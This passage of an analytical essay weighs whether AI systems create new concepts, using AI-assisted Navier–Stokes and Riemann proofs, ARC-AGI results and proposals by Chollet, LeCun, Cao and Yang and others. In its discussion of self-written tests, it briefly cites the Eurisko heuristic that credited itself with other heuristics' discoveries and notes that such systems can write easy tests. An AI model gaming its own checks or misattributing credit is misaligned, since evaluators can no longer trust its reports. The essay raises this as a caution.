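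This is hard because the force must be smooth. We can calculate the force that would produce any fluid motion, so it is easy to write down a singular flow if the force may be singular too. For the force to stay smooth, the other terms in the equations must grow without limit but cancel almost exactly.

The agents could draw on an existing strategy for this. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes how Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed it over several years. Most specialists simulated promising flows on computers and then proved that the simulation errors could not affect the conclusion. Martínez-Zoroa worked without computers. He and Córdoba combined infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved flow, into a single flow with a singularity.

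Their method left one gap. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the forces can add up to one that isn't smooth. A much simpler series shows how this can happen:

sin(4x)/2 + sin(16x)/4 + sin(64x)/8 + …

Every term is a smooth wave, and the total is finite everywhere. But the steepest slopes of successive waves are 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the graph of the total is so jagged that it has no slope at any point. Solving the Millennium problem required choosing layers whose forces add up smoothly while the speeds grow without limit.

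Two teams using AI made progress on this at about the same time. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with several models. By late August they had a proof for the Euler equations, which describe frictionless fluids, in the case where a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. They published it hours before OpenAI's announcement. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

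### What the agents contributed

OpenAI's staff steered the agents a good deal. They started on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and gave different versions of each problem to different groups of agents. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. When nearly 100 of them solved a problem about the Euler equations, the staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. The staff also used Codex, OpenAI's programming system, to collect each group's best insights and share them with the others. About 88 hours after the start, a group of about 10,000 agents had a proof.

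By OpenAI's account, people decided where the agents should look, but the mathematical ideas these people passed on came from the agents' own earlier work. The agents could also read what mathematicians had published. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports Buckmaster's suspicion that OpenAI, or its agents, knew more about his work with Alpöge than the company has admitted. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of that work before it was public. It considers it unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but says it can't rule it out. Experiments with hidden discoveries have the same problem of leaked knowledge, and outsiders can't settle the question here while the model and its training data remain private.

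Several mathematicians give most of the credit to people. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa are the heroes of the story. El Mostrador's *La IA podría reescribir las matemáticas como las conocemos* (2026) reports similar views. Benjamin Antieau of Northwestern University was stunned by the result but stressed that the agents had followed an approach others had been developing for years. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford thinks AI extends what we can prove but not the range of ideas we can explore, and he sees no creative leap.

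But building on other people's ideas doesn't by itself show a lack of creativity. Fanelli discusses Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Other mathematicians had already linked the equation to elliptic curves, and those curves to functions called modular forms. Wiles supplied the missing part, and he and Richard Taylor developed methods that proved useful well beyond Fermat's equation. The agents' way of keeping the force smooth may deserve similar credit if it has other uses. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had not found a way to do this, so the proof must contain something they hadn't published.

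It is hard to find out what that is. OpenAI's 166-page manuscript does not separate the important steps from the routine ones, according to Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University. He told NPR that it could help the field after serious rewriting, but for now it "doesn't teach us much". James Maynard of Oxford said that mathematicians had found it very difficult to extract any understanding from the proof.

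The agents' other result, a proof for the Euler equations, may rely less on the published strategy. It uses no outside force, whereas the version that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa proved in 2023 depended on a rough one. OpenAI says its proofs also differ significantly from those of Buckmaster and Alpöge.

Which problem the agents solved also matters. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Lausanne, told NPR that everyone expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem solved. OpenAI had its agents try all the open Millennium problems, and they solved only this one. We would expect that result if the agents are good at completing existing strategies and poor at finding new ones. The evidence is weak, however, because OpenAI took agents off the other problems within days.

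### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, looked much further from a solution. It is the conjecture that all zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line in the complex plane, apart from some easily described exceptions. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this would give the best possible bound on how far the number of primes below a given size can be from its expected value.

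On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he had proved the hypothesis with Anthropic's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he started from a proof Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. Stepanov had proved a similar statement in a simpler setting that mirrors the whole numbers.

In that setting, polynomials take the place of whole numbers. We can add and multiply them and split them into prime factors, but we can also differentiate them. The task is to show that certain equations don't have too many solutions. Stepanov's method constructs a polynomial of degree d that is zero at each of the N solutions, and whose first m − 1 derivatives are zero there too. Such a polynomial has at most d zeros if we count each of these m times. So

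N × m ≤ d,

and a construction in which m is large compared with d gives a strong limit on N.

This argument doesn't carry over directly, because we can't differentiate a whole number. Alpöge says he found a substitute in a long chain of transformations. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) identifies the transformations as theta lifts, which number theorists have used for decades to turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. According to Alpöge, Claude suggested that the chain's length be the square root of a quantity X in the argument.

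Choosing a length wasn't the only contribution. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. After that, in his words, Claude "far outpaced me". He admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his summary of them, which draws on a machine-written one, might make no sense. His account is therefore good evidence about where the approach came from but much weaker evidence about what Claude added to it.

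On the same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster also published a 79-page paper on Navier–Stokes in which the fluid breaks down without any outside force, a case OpenAI's theorem had left open. The proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not released when the newspaper reported the result.

### Checked but not understood

Both Millennium proofs exist in Lean, a programming language in which software checks every step of an argument. People still have to confirm that the theorem stated in the code is the one they intended to prove. NPR quotes Gómez-Serrano as saying that the code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof compiled and that mathematicians seem to agree the result is correct. The Royal Spanish Mathematical Society was more reserved, according to El Mostrador, calling the result a proposed solution and asking for independent validation.

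Alpöge released the Riemann proof only as Lean code. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that it is 17 million lines long and that independent mathematicians, using several proof checkers, confirmed the next day that all the steps are valid. Hindustan Times wrote later that week that nobody outside the team had reported checking whether the theorem proved in the code is the real hypothesis. But Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes a Lean community statement expressing "full confidence" in the proof of the hypothesis, which suggests that its members had checked this too.

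Official recognition will take longer. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the Clay Institute requires a solution to appear in a suitable publication and win general acceptance, and it considers a prize only after two years. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize for Navier–Stokes.

In March 2026 Terence Tao, a Fields medalist, told an interviewer that mathematicians value the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are fairly sure a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas. If they were right, the Riemann proof must contain a new idea of one kind or the other, and somebody should eventually be able to find it in the code.

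But the expectation may have been wrong. Alpöge says that the hypothesis "should be easy" and expects most of his argument to turn out to be unnecessary. Proofs about the mutilated chessboard can run to millions of steps when they lack a suitable concept, and the seventeen million lines of this proof might have the same cause. Or most of those lines might be clutter, because Lean proofs are much longer than ordinary ones and Alpöge admits that his code is full of garbage.

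Months before Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Maria Masullo shared a 900-page draft of a different proof, written without AI, with other mathematicians, who are still working through it. If it is correct, comparing the two proofs may help in judging the machine's contribution. That contribution will look less distinctive if the proofs share their central ideas; otherwise, mathematicians will have two approaches to learn from.

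Mathematicians disagree about how to regard a proof that its author can't explain. Brian Conrad of Stanford called the release of the Riemann proof outrageous. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended it, borrowing Daniel Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book. In his view, Alpöge found the book containing the proof and took it off the shelf, without claiming to have written it in the traditional sense.

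The library image makes the discovery sound more passive than it was. A blind search of such a library would never end, so a system that finds the right book must be very good at choosing where to look. But Calegari's description fits the limits of Lean, which can confirm that a proof is valid but can't identify which of its definitions are worth reusing. Cao and Yang observe that AI has advanced fastest where a program can easily check results, and they consider judging the worth of a new concept a separate and harder problem.

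### Applying Fanelli's criteria

Fanelli proposes four kinds of evidence that a system has escaped from an unsuitable representation. The system should identify the representation as the common obstacle behind several problems, replace it without being told what to use, and make methods easier to transfer between problems. Other people should also be able to reuse the new representation. The two Millennium proofs are the best-documented cases so far.

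| Criterion | Navier–Stokes (OpenAI's agents) | Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already left the usual approach | Alpöge chose the approach |
| Replacement | The agents followed the published strategy and obtained a smooth force | Alpöge reports finding the chain of transformations; Claude suggested its length |
| Beneficial transfer | The agents had their own Euler proof to work from, but how much it helped is unclear | The method also proves the generalised hypothesis |
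| Reuse | None reported by late November 2026 | None reported by late November 2026 |

On this evidence, neither system diagnosed a bad representation by itself. The replacement criterion is harder to judge because OpenAI has described its prompts in general terms but not what the agents wrote in their 2.7 million messages to one another. Some agents may have considered a different representation before settling on the published strategy.

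There is some evidence of transfer in the Riemann case, because the same method deals with all the functions covered by the generalised hypothesis, a much wider family than the original covers. Fanelli, however, asks for easier movement between several different problems, and a more general version of one problem doesn't quite meet that criterion. Mathematicians could find more transfer. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, quoted by IBTimes Australia, says that a proof people understood would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone". That would be a clear case of the reorganisation Fanelli has in mind.

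Reuse will take years to judge. Fanelli requires that people be able to take a new idea out of the system and use it. The idea need not be clear at once, since many important structures in mathematics made sense only after others had worked on them for a long time. Anyone can download the Lean code, but a definition somewhere in its 17 million lines is of little use until somebody finds it and explains what it does.

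The criteria are also designed for a system that works alone, but people and machines produced both proofs together. If mathematicians extract a powerful new concept from the Riemann proof, it may be impossible to say whether Alpöge or Claude invented it. Fanelli notes that this difficulty is common in the history of mathematics, where a conceptual change is often the work of several people over decades.

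### Two predictions about language models

The proofs also test claims critics made about language models in advance. Benson-Tilsen had roughly accepted a three-year forecast that no language model would produce a widely adopted new concept, and by late November 2026 neither of the Millennium proofs had refuted it. But the proofs came at the very end of the three years, and concepts rarely spread within weeks, so the lack of wide adoption is little evidence about whether the proofs contain new concepts.

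Benson-Tilsen also said that insightful science done without help would count against his view. If OpenAI's account is accurate, its agents had little mathematical help beyond what they could read. Mathematicians can't yet tell whether the agents' proof is insightful.

The evidence counts more strongly against Roitblat's claim that language models only paraphrase patterns in their training text. The published work on Navier–Stokes had got only as far as a force that wasn't smooth, and the agents' solution used a smooth one. Unless an unpublished solution leaked into their training or their prompts, they had no finished argument to paraphrase. Roitblat could reply that the agents paraphrased many smaller patterns and joined them together, but a system that can settle a question open for about ninety years this way can do much more than the word "paraphrase" suggests.

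## Does creating representations need a different method?

Language models have solved hard problems without clearly producing a new concept. Some researchers think a system needs new mechanisms to create representations, while others expect more training, search and checking to be enough. Wiggins's formal account of creativity suggests that this is a false contrast, because changing a conceptual space is itself a search.

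### Chollet's case for program search

François Chollet designed ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that proved unusually hard for AI systems. In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he divides intelligence into the ability to extract reusable abstractions from experience and the ability to recombine them on the spot in new situations. He thinks a fairly small number of basic ideas, endlessly recombined, is enough to describe the world. But Cao and Yang regard recombination as movement within an old space. All three think present methods lack something, but they disagree about what it is.

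Chollet also distinguishes two ways of forming an abstraction. The first relies on similarity. After seeing many beetles, for example, you can remember a few typical ones and compare each new beetle with them. Neural networks are good at this. The second relies on exact structure, as when a programmer notices that two functions contain the same steps and writes one function to replace both. Chollet thinks networks have almost no ability to do this. A few lines of Python can sort lists of any length, but a network trained to sort lists of five numbers needs a great deal of data, still makes occasional mistakes, and has to be retrained for lists of ten.

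He therefore proposes to combine networks with program synthesis, which searches for a program that turns example inputs into the right outputs. The number of possible programs grows very quickly with their length, so a network trained on earlier searches would guide each new one. When the system wrote similar subroutines for several tasks, it would save a general version in a shared library. DreamCoder already does most of this on a small scale.

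Chollet overstates the limits of neural networks. The small transformers that learned modular addition found an exact method from examples alone and applied it to new pairs of numbers. But they could add only the 113 numbers they had symbols for, whereas the addition taught in schools works for numbers of any length.

### What the ARC results changed

In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Chollet reports that between 2019 and 2025, developers scaled up plain language models about 50,000-fold, but the models' scores on the first version rose only from 0% to around 10%. Scores jumped in late 2024, when systems began to search for solutions or adjust their parameters during the test. On the harder second version, plain models scored about 0%, and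 Chollet concluded that the new techniques would not be enough either.

By November 2026, the leading models had almost solved the ARC-AGI benchmarks. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules and goals the player must discover by playing.

How the models play is more relevant here than their scores. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an earlier OpenAI model invented a compact notation for the games. In one game with a rotating hub and parts that change length, it used short expressions to record the mechanism's state and the order in which to extend or shorten each part. When it could also run code, it wrote a maze solver for another game, then added modules for combat and patrolling guards. Nobody had given it these representations. In Fanelli's terms, they were new to the interaction,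 though not to mathematics or programming.

Both sides can claim this result. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) finds it vindicating that an OpenAI product now builds them, but says nobody knows how robust the ability is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the system to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, all familiar methods. Both accounts could be right if ordinary training taught a network to write symbolic programs. Chollet would then have correctly identified the missing ability but underestimated how far networks could acquire it. Outsiders can't confirm this, because OpenAI has not explained how the system works.

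Chollet reviewed the post by ARC Prize, the foundation he set up with Mike Knoop. The post calls the result a milestone but does not claim that the model has general intelligence. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes Knoop as saying that evidence of general intelligence is lacking. The games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, and the foundation is now considering how to test open-ended innovation.

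Astra also used fewer moves than the median tested person on 96% of the levels. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in turning experience and prior knowledge into success in new situations, so this counts in the model's favour. But the number of moves doesn't account for the model's training before the game.

### LeCun's world models and Deutsch's explanations

Yann LeCun proposed a different design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). A network that predicts every pixel of a video wastes computation on details that nobody can predict, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. LeCun's network instead encodes the present and future scenes, and learns to predict the future encoding from the present one. Training can then remove unpredictable details from the encodings, while further conditions keep them informative. A planner uses the predictions to choose actions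 that keep a penalty score low.

This method learns representations, but the chessboard shows a limit to what it would find. The difference between the two colour counts is 2 in every state the solver can reach. That makes it predictable but useless for telling states apart, so training that rewards informative encodings wouldn't reward recording it. Training on boards with different squares missing could change that. LeCun's design also requires its designers to specify the basic cost functions, although a trainable part learns to predict their values.

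The physicist David Deutsch argues in *Creative Blocks* (2012) that the missing element is philosophical. He thinks general intelligence must be possible in a computer, because a universal computer can simulate any physical process, including a brain, but that programmers have failed to create it because they lack a theory of how minds create explanations. Following Karl Popper, he holds that people gain knowledge by guessing at explanations and criticising them, not by extrapolating from experience. He gives the example that for most of his life he had seen only years that began with "19", yet he wasn't surprised when they began with "20".

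This example shows that a learner fails if it considers only the first two digits. A learner that also considers the rule "add one each year" would have predicted the change after seeing the same calendars. Deutsch could reply that the learner needs the concept of counting first, which leaves open the question of where representations come from. But he doesn't show that we need a theory before we can build a system that explains things, and evolution produced people without a theory.

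### The verifier gap

Cao and Yang describe two obstacles. The vocabulary gap is the difficulty of inventing new primitives and keeping them in use. The verifier gap, which they consider deeper, is the difficulty of deciding which new primitives are worth keeping.

Part of the verifier gap is only delay. A drug may need years of clinical trials, so the result comes too late to guide a program that tests thousands of candidates, but researchers know what a successful trial would look like. The gap is harder to close for concepts whose value depends on problems that nobody can state yet.

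Complex numbers illustrate both the gap and a way to narrow it. The equation x³ = 15x + 4 has the solution 4, but the standard formula for such equations gives

∛(2 + √−121) + ∛(2 − √−121).

In 1572, Rafael Bombelli treated √−1 as a number and found that the two cube roots are 2 + √−1 and 2 − √−1, which add up to 4. His contemporaries could see some value in this, because it made sense of a formula they already used. But much of the value of complex numbers came from questions that couldn't be asked without them, such as whether every polynomial of degree n has n complex roots, counting repeated ones.

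Cao and Yang's own compression condition has the same difficulty, because someone must know which tasks belong to the family before adding up the savings. In the toy example with the 12-symbol fragment, a judge who had seen only one of the ten tasks would have discarded the name. If some of the later tasks could not be stated without the name, no survey of existing tasks would correct the mistake.

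One response is to keep concepts that seem useless. Cao and Yang point out that scientists collectively do this when many of them follow their curiosity in different directions, and suggest that AI may need populations of agents that do the same. But keeping every concept greatly enlarges the search. Adding 1,000 concepts to a set of 10 primitives raises the number of five-step sequences from 100,000 to about 10^15.

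People haven't closed the verifier gap either. Bombelli didn't foresee modern algebra, and scientists have certainly neglected ideas that would have been useful. To match human inventors, a machine therefore only has to be about as good as they are at deciding which ideas to keep, even if it can't predict what those ideas will lead to. An idea's usefulness on old problems will often help it decide.

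Cao and Yang propose several changes to how developers build AI systems:

- Training should reward useful changes of representation as well as correct answers.
- Training data should show how concepts arose, including the problems that resisted the old vocabulary and the later ones that the new concept made easier.
- Systems should keep new primitives in a lasting store, remove those that stop being useful, and eventually train the best ones into the model.
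- Where real results come late, systems should use provisional measures of value, such as compression, and correct them when the results arrive.
- Systems should devise new tests and experiments for their new concepts.

The last proposal is the most ambitious and the least developed. A system that writes its own tests can write easy ones, and Cao and Yang cite a heuristic in Eurisko that recorded itself as the source of other heuristics' discoveries. They describe their framework as mainly diagnostic and don't test any of the proposals.

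They also argue that predicting the next word rewards abstraction only indirectly. This is true, but it doesn't show that indirect reward is too weak. The modular-addition networks were rewarded only for correct answers, and they still developed their circular representation.

### Recursive Concept Evolution

*Recursive Concept Evolution for Compositional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chaudhry, 2026) describes one attempt at new machinery that has several of these features. Chaudhry claims that the method lets a language model create concepts while it is working. The base model, Mistral-7B, has 32 layers and represents each piece of text as a list of 4,096 numbers, called its hidden state. The method changes the hidden state after one layer and leaves the model's own parameters unchanged.

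A "concept" here is a set of 16 directions in the space of hidden states, stored as a matrix B. A small network, called a gate, chooses two concepts for each input and gives each a weight g. The method then replaces the hidden state h by

h + the sum of g × BBᵀh over the chosen concepts,

where BBᵀh is the part of h that lies along the concept's directions. The library of concepts changes in four steps:

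1. If the model is very unsure of the next word, another small network proposes new concepts.
2. The best candidate enters the library if its benefit exceeds a cost for complexity.
3. The system merges concepts that work better together.
4. It removes concepts that it rarely uses.

Chaudhry reports large gains with only 4% more computation than the model uses alone. The table compares the method with DisCO, the strongest of five alternatives, which trains the model on reasoning tasks.

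| Benchmark | Mistral-7B alone | With DisCO | With Recursive Concept Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 12.4% | 19.7% | 28.0% |
| MATH | 28.6% | 41.3% | 47.4% |
| Big-Bench Hard | 51.3% | 64.8% | 70.5% |
| GPQA | 24.1% | 34.2% | 41.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.2% | 13.8% | 18.7% |

There are good reasons to doubt these figures. Chollet puts plain language models at about 0% on ARC-AGI-2, so 12.4% for a small, unaided model is hard to believe. Chaudhry's results for two other models are projections, but the paper uses them as evidence that the method works at a larger scale. Five of the references have consecutive identification numbers that look like placeholders.

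The mathematics doesn't support the central claim either. Chaudhry says that a concept adds a dimension to the model's representation if it points in a direction the hidden states don't use. Suppose every hidden state has the form (x, 0), and the concept is the vertical direction. Since (x, 0) has no vertical component, the method changes nothing. A diagonal concept with weight 1 turns (2, 0) into (3, 1) and (4, 0) into (6, 2), but these points still lie on a single line. The method can add a dimension only if the weights vary from one input to another.

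The selection rule makes this worse. It picks the candidate that best reconstructs the current hidden state, which favours directions the model already uses. Chaudhry intends part of the rule to penalise complex concepts, but that penalty is the same for every new candidate, because each consists of 16 perpendicular directions of length 1. The trigger is also unreliable, because it may fire when the model gives two synonyms similar probabilities and will not fire when the model gives a wrong answer high probability.

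The added concepts could still help, because training continues to adjust them. But the scores come from a library of 47 concepts that the system built over 10,000 training steps, so the scores don't show that the model formed a concept while solving a test problem. Chaudhry reports no independent replication, though one would take little compute, since at the stated speed training takes just over eight hours on a single graphics card.

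### The case for present methods

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, make a detailed case for that existing method in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They accept that a system that only imitates human text will inherit human ways of thinking. A system trained on the thought of earlier centuries might have explained the physical world through spirits or Newton's mechanics. People got beyond such ideas by testing them against the world, and Silver and Sutton expect agents to do the same through long periods of trial and error. They think agents could also discover better ways of reasoning than human language provides.

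Silver and Sutton's example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more by practising with a proof checker. They argue that existing technology, with suitable algorithms, is a good enough foundation for the wider programme. They are defending reinforcement learning, not the view that training larger models on more text will be enough.

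They also address the verifier gap by having agents learn from measurable results in the world, such as a patient's heart rate or the outcome of an experiment. Training then strengthens internal concepts that lead to better results, so nobody has to judge the concepts directly. This works for concepts that improve results during training, but not for those whose benefits come decades later or whose benefits nobody has thought to measure.

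Cao and Yang reply that bigger models, more data and longer searches improve performance within a representation but don't necessarily help a system create one. They rank systems by how much control each has over its vocabulary and standards of success. Language models that only answer questions are at the bottom. Next come systems that improve their answers with a fixed checker, followed by systems such as DreamCoder that extend their vocabulary for tasks people supply. In July 2026, no system had reached the top level, where a system also revises its standards. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents would not have reached it, because people supplied the problem and the standard of proof.

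But an empty top level doesn't show that present methods can't reach it. Cao and Yang cite a theorem by Avestimehr and colleagues that would be a stronger argument that they can't. Under the theorem, a system that retrains itself cannot discover anything outside the range of its initial outputs if retraining never widens that range. Almost every text is already within a language model's range, though, so the theorem doesn't rule out that training could make the right ones likely enough to find.

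### Searching a space of spaces

Wiggins's account blurs the contrast between searching and creating representations. He describes a creative system as having three sets of rules, R (for defining the space), T (for moving through it) and E (for judging items), along with a universe of possible items, a language for writing the rules, and interpreters that apply them.

To describe a change of rules, Wiggins takes the rules themselves as the items of a second search. This search has its own R, T and E, written in a higher language. Here is how that could work on the mutilated chessboard, using labels for the squares as the new representation:

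| | Searching for a covering | Searching for a representation |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Arrangements of dominoes | Ways of labelling the squares 0 or 1 |
| R, the space | Dominoes lie on the board and don't overlap | The label is the remainder when a × row + b × column is divided by 2 |
| T, the moves | Add a domino, and go back when stuck | Try 0 and 1 for a and for b |
| E, the evaluation | Do the dominoes cover all 62 squares? | Does every domino cover both labels, and are there unequal numbers of the two? |

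The second search has only four candidates. If a and b are both 0, all the squares have the same label. If only one of them is 1, the labels form stripes, and some dominoes cover two squares with the same label. If both are 1, the labels form the usual chessboard colouring. This colouring passes the test and proves that no covering exists, so an ordinary search has found the new representation.

One objection is that the higher search also needs a representation and an evaluator, so the creative work shifts to designing that search. People chose to label squares by remainders and wrote the test, which contains the key step in McCarthy's analysis, that each domino covers one square of each colour.

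The higher space can also be far larger. If we allow any labelling of the 62 squares with 0 and 1, there are 2^62 candidates, or about 4.6 × 10^18. Only two pass the test, and they differ only in which colour is called 0. But the size of the space doesn't matter if the system has a good rule for searching it. If we label one square and give each neighbour the opposite label, the other 61 labels follow without guessing.

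One could add a third search for the rules of the second, then a fourth, and so on. A universal programming language stops this regress for the search spaces, because it can express every computable set of rules at every level. Universal search would eventually try them all, though far too slowly. Choosing the evaluators is harder, because every search needs a standard of success, and a language that can express all the standards doesn't determine which one to use.

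Hein and Condat, in *Can Machines Design?*, end the regress by combining Wiggins's account with a Gödel machine. Their machine designs things according to rules that its proof searcher can replace, and it evaluates new rules by a further measure of utility. They left a working version for future research. Such a version would still have to prove the value of each new concept by a standard it already had, and Cao and Yang consider this impossible for the most important concepts.

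Wiggins's reduction therefore shows that creating representations doesn't require a method other than search. Researchers still have to find out whether present methods can guide and judge the higher-level search well.

### Evidence that would help decide

The best evidence for new machinery would come from a controlled comparison. Researchers could give two copies of a model the same amount of compute and add a lasting store of primitives, or a program search, to only one of them. Both would attempt families of problems that become easier after a change of representation nobody has told them about, as Fanelli suggests. If the enhanced copy did better, and lost its advantage when researchers deleted the primitives it had created, they could attribute the improvement to the new machinery. Studies of library learning show why researchers need to check both how much compute each copy uses and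 whether the enhanced copy reuses its primitives.

Present methods would look sufficient if more training of a known kind made models steadily better at the same problems, and if people adopted some of the concepts the models produced. The ARC results point in this direction, but they come from systems whose developers disclose little about how the systems work. Open models with published training methods would provide better evidence.

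No experiment could refute Wiggins's reduction for computable rules, because any change a program makes to its rules is a step in some space of rule sets. Experiments could still test whether the reduction is useful. If it is, improvements that help with ordinary search, such as better guidance and more accurate tests, should also help systems find good definitions. In an early example, better guidance in choosing definitions sped up one of the SAT solvers that add their own variables.

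Testing for the verifier gap requires a longer experiment. Researchers could ask a system to rank its new concepts by expected value, publish the ranking, and compare it ten or twenty years later with the concepts people came to use. Human experts could rank the same concepts at the same time, to show whether the system judged worse than they did.
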